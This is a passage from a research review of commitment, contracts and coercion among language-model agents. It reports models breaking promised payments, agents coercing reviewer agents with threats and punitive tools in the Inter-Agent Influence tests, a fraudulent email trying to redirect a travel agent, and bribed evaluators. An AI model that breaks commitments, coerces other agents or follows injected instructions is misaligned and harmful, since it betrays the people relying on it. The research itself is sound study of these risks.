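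Weaker models had trouble using the mechanisms. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that joining the mediator was its best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". In an extra game where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, every mechanism except contracts brought GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B close to the full payoff of 5. With contracts, both averaged about 3.5, roughly what they got with no mechanism.

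Newer models have since replaced all six, and the ranking of the mechanisms may not hold for them. Contracts beat mediation in the mixed population largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to join a good mediator, and the difference disappeared once selection had reduced those two models' share of the population.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

CoopEval's contracts consist of a few numbers, so they need no interpretation. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language for a longer game. Two players cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has a few green chips. Only a player that reaches the far corner scores, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip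 left.

The players can promise to pay for each other's future moves, but either can refuse to pay when the time comes. This creates a commitment problem, since a player that no longer needs help has no reason to keep paying. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, played against copies of themselves with instructions to be selfish. On average, players failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

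Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate a contract before the first move, stating who would pay for which squares. In one version, a separate model acting as judge turned the agreement into a structured list. Both players had to approve the list, and a program then transferred the chips. In the other version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move to decide whether the contract covered that move.

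| | Joint reward on all boards, as a share of the maximum | Both players finished, on boards where each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 61% |
| Contract enforced by program | 0.89 | 79% |
| Natural-language contract applied by a judge | 0.75 | 46% |

Only three of the 1,155 moves the judge approved under natural-language contracts were errors, so the judge was not the obvious weak point, although this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Wyse and colleagues blame the players for relying too much on their contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so some further trading was necessary. Players with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for players with program-enforced contracts. When they declined to trade, the first group cited the contract 94 per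 cent of the time and the second group 74 per cent.

Program enforcement did not make players more honest. They still broke 29 per cent of the promises they made outside the contract, but they made fewer such promises because they depended on them less. In a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot, the program-enforced contract raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. If the contracts help mainly by solving a commitment problem, the gain should be small in this version, since an immediate swap requires little trust.

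The benefit was clearest when an unreliable model was paired with a more reliable one. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1, moving first against Qwen3-30B, averaged 0 without a contract and 54 with the program-enforced one. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player had no significant gain. Most results come from a single run per board for each model, and the models are out of date.

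### Who enforces the deal outside a game?

In both studies, the researchers' own software enforced the deals, and no player could tamper with it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argued that Cooperative AI research had often taken a trustworthy enforcer for granted. Its evidence comes from blockchains, shared ledgers on which smart contracts already handle large sums. The operators who decide the order of transactions can see other people's commitments before they take effect, and can profit by inserting their own just before or after. Similarly, an auction operator could look at the bids and add a fake one to raise the price.

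Enforcers can also take bribes. In one of the paper's examples, a random signal tells two drivers at a crossing what to do, and each averages 4.3 points per round by obeying. A driver favoured every time would get 7, so they could pay the signal's operator a bribe of up to 2.7 points per round without losing out. No single signal would prove the fraud, because the signals are supposed to be random. Agents can also lie to an honest mediator about their situation, or block rivals' messages so that only their own commitment arrives.

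Sun and colleagues describe two defences. A device can prove cryptographically that it ran as promised, which was slow and expensive for AI models in 2023. Or someone can monitor the device and punish violations, but this fails when a single violation earns more than the penalty. They cite an incident where this imbalance led to a $20 million loss. Most of them worked at organisations that build or invest in blockchain technology, so they knew these attacks well but also had a stake in the remedy. Their main request, for tests of cooperating agents under real incentives, does not depend on that remedy.

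Two of them later helped develop a partial answer. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it, and an investor who could then use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the agents inspect the idea and bargain. If both accept a deal, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. This is close to the commitment to forget that Hammond and colleagues suggested.

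The model allows for dishonest hardware providers by splitting the secret among several of them. Suppose three would have to collude to steal it, each has an even chance of being caught, and one detection exposes the whole group. They escape with probability 1/8, so each expects to gain a third of the secret's value with that probability and to incur the penalty with probability 7/8. Theft is unprofitable if the secret is worth up to 21 times the penalty. With one provider, the limit would equal the penalty. The result is theoretical, and the protection does not extend to secrets worth more than the limit.

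In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to prevent breaches altogether. An agent must attach a mathematical proof that each action complies with the contract, and a checking program blocks any action whose proof fails. In their example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The checker blocks the agent when it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and again when it receives a fraudulent email containing instructions to send the passport elsewhere. The agency receives €300 held in escrow only after the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa.

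The guarantee holds even if an agent is malicious, so neither side has to trust the other's agent, though both must trust the checker, the software around it, and the descriptions of what each tool does. The design covers only one agent under one contract, which leaves open how several agents could make binding commitments that depend on each other's behaviour.

Some contract terms also require judgement. In the travel example, another AI model rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as true. Similarly, payment systems for AI agents already use an evaluator agent to inspect the work before releasing the money. *SoK* (2026), a security survey of commerce between AI agents, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it. For high-value deals, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human approval beforehand, named arbitrators and a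 period for cancelling. These safeguards can undo a bad agreement, but only as quickly as people can act.

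## Does the ability to commit help cooperation or enable coercion?

A device that can hold an agent to a promise can also hold it to a threat. Many threats are not credible without such a device because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. Suppose Ann demands a concession from Ben and threatens to destroy 2 points of his payoff, which would reduce her own payoff by 0.5. If Ben refuses, Ann gains nothing by punishing him, so he can expect her to back down. The threat becomes credible only when Ann binds herself to carry it out and Ben knows that she has.

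Their contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much Ann can gain from such a threat. Because only Ann can propose a contract, she could already take 3 of the 4 they earn together, leaving Ben with the 1 he would get without a deal. Suppose she first binds herself to inflict the loss of 2 if he refuses to sign.

| | Ben's no-deal payoff | Most that Ann can take | What Ben is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
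| No threat | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Binding threat | −1 | 5 | −1 |

Ann can take more than the two of them earn together because Ben pays her 3 when he signs, which is the 2 he will earn plus 1 he already had. He still signs voluntarily, since refusing would leave him no better off and Ann can ask for slightly less to make signing the better choice. Both then cooperate, and Ann never has to carry out the threat. A researcher who measured only total reward would rate the two deals as equally successful.

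Consent therefore does not rule out coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as trying to get something from another through threats or force. Ben's signing shows only that he prefers the deal to the punishment. To see the coercion, one has to compare his payoff with what he would have got if Ann could not have threatened him.

### The argument that cooperative skill does more good than harm

Dafoe and colleagues recognised in 2020 that commitment makes threats credible as well as promises. They also warned that agents can cooperate at other people's expense, as when bidders in an auction collude on prices or criminals use reputation systems to trade on the dark web. In the Gifting game described earlier, for example, two agents with contracts shared the whole prize and left the third with nothing. But some coercion supports cooperation. Anyone who signs a legal contract accepts punishment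 for breaking it, so others can rely on them to keep it.

On balance they were optimistic. Their "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" holds that large, widely distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall. They support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

One theoretical argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. If many agents become better at cooperating, the benefits should often outweigh the harm, though Dafoe and colleagues accept that this depends on the social context. This argument relies heavily on its definition of cooperation. Ben takes part in the coerced deal and gains more than he would by refusing, but he would be better off if Ann had never been able to commit.

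The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. For example, single cells gave rise to complex organisms, and tribes to cities and states. But Dafoe and colleagues also say that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, and that a working state needs a monopoly on violence. Coercion played such a large part in this history that it is hard to credit cooperation alone for the outcome.

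### Do coercive abilities cancel out?

Their other theoretical argument is more directly about threats. Dafoe and colleagues expect mutual gains in coercive ability to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train gain little advantage over each other, while gains in cooperative ability add up. They consider this most true of coercion that only transfers wealth. They argue that even destructive abilities will often cancel out through deterrence, and cite the restraint that leaders with nuclear weapons have shown towards each other.

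Both chess players train, but in the example above only Ann could bind herself, and she gained 2 at Ben's expense. Giving both of them this ability may not prevent such an outcome. Suppose both bind themselves so that each loses 2 if they reach no deal, making their no-deal payoffs −1 each. If they divide the gains from a deal equally, each gains 3 and ends up with 2, as they would without the threats. But if only Ann can propose contracts, she can still take 5 and leave Ben with −1, because he would do no better by refusing. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the effect of unequal capabilities on cooperation among the questions it wants researchers to study.

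In the game of Chicken, one driver gains by visibly giving up the power to steer, but if both do so at once they crash, which is the worst outcome in the game. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this dynamic can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully. He had in mind agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, and so make threats when they expect them to work and give in to credible threats from others. An agent gains the advantage if the other learns of its commitment while still free to respond.

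In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two advanced AI systems bind themselves to punish bullies, but use different formulas for a fair share. When they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war, although both commitments were meant as self-defence. He argued that the stakes justified much more work on preventing this outcome, but did not present it as the likely one.

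A target can also make threats unprofitable without always refusing. Suppose Ben thinks 2 each is fair, and commits to signing Ann's demand for 5 only with probability *q*. Ann expects 5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). If *q* is below one third, this is less than 2, so she would do better to ask for an equal split. This works only if she learns of Ben's rule before binding herself. If she doesn't, or if the two disagree about what is fair, she ends up punishing him more than two thirds of the time.

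### Does it help to require everyone's consent?

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. They also suggested that cheap talk, or non-binding messages, might favour cooperation, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. But an agent cannot protect itself from a binding threat by ignoring it.

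Economic theory gives the suggestion some support. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied players who can each make binding offers to pay others depending on what everyone does. They found that such offers do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players know everything relevant and contracting is free.

A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 instead of 3, and Ann and Ben plan to get 2 each by paying each other to cooperate. Ann can do better by promising Ben slightly more than 1 if he cooperates while she defects, and promising to return anything he pays her for cooperating. She then prefers to defect, and Ben prefers to cooperate because he would get only 1 by defecting too. Ann ends up with almost 2.5, but the total falls from 4 to 3.5. With the original payoff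 of 3, she would get just under 2 and have no reason to make these promises.

If payments took effect only when both players had signed, Ann could not rewrite the terms alone. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes than players who make them simultaneously.

Requiring consent has limits, though. Ann's coercive contract was multilateral, and Ben signed it, but her advantage came from a unilateral commitment she had made beforehand. Requiring every party's signature would protect Ben only if Ann also couldn't commit to threats outside the contract. Courts can refuse to enforce agreements signed under duress, but an automatic device would first have to detect the threat. Requiring consent also doesn't protect outsiders, such as the third player in Gifting, because the contract doesn't need their signatures.

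### Extortion, rigidity and the "Dead Hand"

In the Foundation's 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues describe the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use. One example is ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data. Victims are more likely to pay if the attacker can commit to restoring the data afterwards. The credible promise makes extortion more profitable, so allowing promises and banning threats would not be enough to prevent coercion. They also warn that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent if their owners can tie credible threats to complicated demands.

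A commitment can also harm the agent that makes it. If an agent commits to a generous course of action, others may exploit it. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose "Endless Shrimp" offer has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

Rigid commitments are more dangerous when the stakes are high. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. It was meant to deter an attack by making retaliation certain, but that certainty also left little chance to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. This complicates the argument that destructive abilities cancel out through deterrence.

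Hammond and colleagues pair this with a 2003 incident in the Iraq war, in which an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it. Nobody had given up the power to intervene, so the incident is better evidence about excessive trust in automation than about commitment.

Mistakes can also spread. An agent may commit based on poor information, or without knowing that someone else has made an incompatible commitment. In a network of agents, a few commitments can trigger many more and do much more damage than the original agents could have done.

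Hammond and colleagues note, however, that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. For example, being able to commit raises Ann's payoff from 3 to 5. People will therefore want to build agents that can commit, but this does not mean that everyone else will benefit.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to keep people involved. US legislators have tried to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar limits in other high-stakes settings. But a commitment may be credible only because nobody can intervene, which gives those who want credibility a reason to remove people. People may also defer to the machine, as the operators did in 2003.

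Another option is to build agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. This could have prevented the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems. It could also weaken useful promises, because a partner has less reason to rely on an agreement that the other side can reopen. A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would be a milder limit. Agents would have time to notice a clash and withdraw, though they might race to exploit the delay.

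Reputation and shared norms can create trust without a device that enforces threats. Hammond and colleagues propose giving agents unique identifiers, so that a bad record stays attached to the agent that earned it. They also propose rules on who is liable for the harm agents cause. Agents could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but that may be a poor strategy, because an agent takes a loss each time it punishes and must then escape retaliation. A reputation system also needs monitoring, which can intrude on privacy. Cryptographic methods can reduce this problem by proving facts about an agent without revealing everything it does. The language models in CoopEval used their partners' records badly, so better records might not have been enough to make them cooperate.

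Transparency goes further by letting agents simulate each other or read each other's code before they interact, although code reading is still untried. But transparency would also help an agent prove that it will carry out a threat.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

A different approach is to accept that some threats will be made and try to make them harmless if they are carried out. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Ben's business unless he leaves the market. Ben could tell his AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as the adverts. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Ben loses nothing.

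The new aim is called a surrogate goal. It is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Ben does not have to work out whether his rival is likely to threaten him, or how much to offer to be left alone.

Surrogate goals do not stop coercion, since Ben's agent may still give in and leave the market. The method also depends on commitment, because the rival has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. And if the agent treats both threats alike, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Ben could make his agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat, but it would then also be less willing to yield to a rival that ignores surrogate goals, which Ben may not want.

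*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could only give in or refuse. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers wrote longer instructions to make the default behaviour more varied and sensible.

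They then compared several ways of adding the goal. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt. Another was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples. A third used three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and one to respond to the translation. The last prompt, which produces the final decision, doesn't include the information that the original threat was harmless.

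| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in decisions about burning money where nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three separate prompts | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios. This column matters because an agent with a surrogate goal should not waste resources trying to stop people from burning money in general, for example by campaigning against an art installation. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects overall. It worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and all the models are now old.

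These tests show that a model can respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. They do not show that threateners would switch to the harmless kind, because no agent in the experiment chose which threats to make. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract under each kind of threat, and note that realistic cases may have no obvious substitute, for instance when the original threat would draw in a third party.

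### Differential progress and the measurement of coercion

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to these risks with a policy of differential progress. It aims to support research that advances capabilities likely to raise welfare in many environments faster than it advances those also useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others.

This policy is hard to apply to commitment because most enforcement devices work equally well for cooperative and coercive terms. Research could still favour cooperation if it focused on devices that require consent, or on ways to recognise and reject coercive terms. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the Foundation and its partners invite researchers to stress-test protocols for identity, reputation and commitment between agents. These tests could expose ways to misuse a device, but making the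 device more reliable could also make threats more credible.

To apply the policy, funders need a way to tell how coercive a system could be. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project from 2025 to 2026. Her task is to develop practical measures of the capabilities behind coercion, including those that make commitments credible, and to model the risks at different capability levels. Hatz also leads a working group that Dafoe advises, according to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*. By March 2026, the group's publications listed by Uppsala University included work on nuclear analogies in AI governance and on the views of US local officials, but no measure of coercive capabilities.

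*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured coercive behaviour directly, in tests where one AI agent tried to coerce another into approving something the second agent was reviewing. The attackers punished their targets as a demonstration in 65 per cent of coercion transcripts and made conditional threats in 54 per cent. Punishing first may make later threats believable without a commitment device. Two Claude models made threats in fewer than 1 per cent of their transcripts but used a punitive tool in about a quarter, so a test that checked only their messages would have missed most of the coercion.

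Targets that rejected a request despite a threat named the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the time said it had no bearing on their assessment. Targets that approved never gave the threats as a reason, but this is weak evidence that the threats had no effect, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it.
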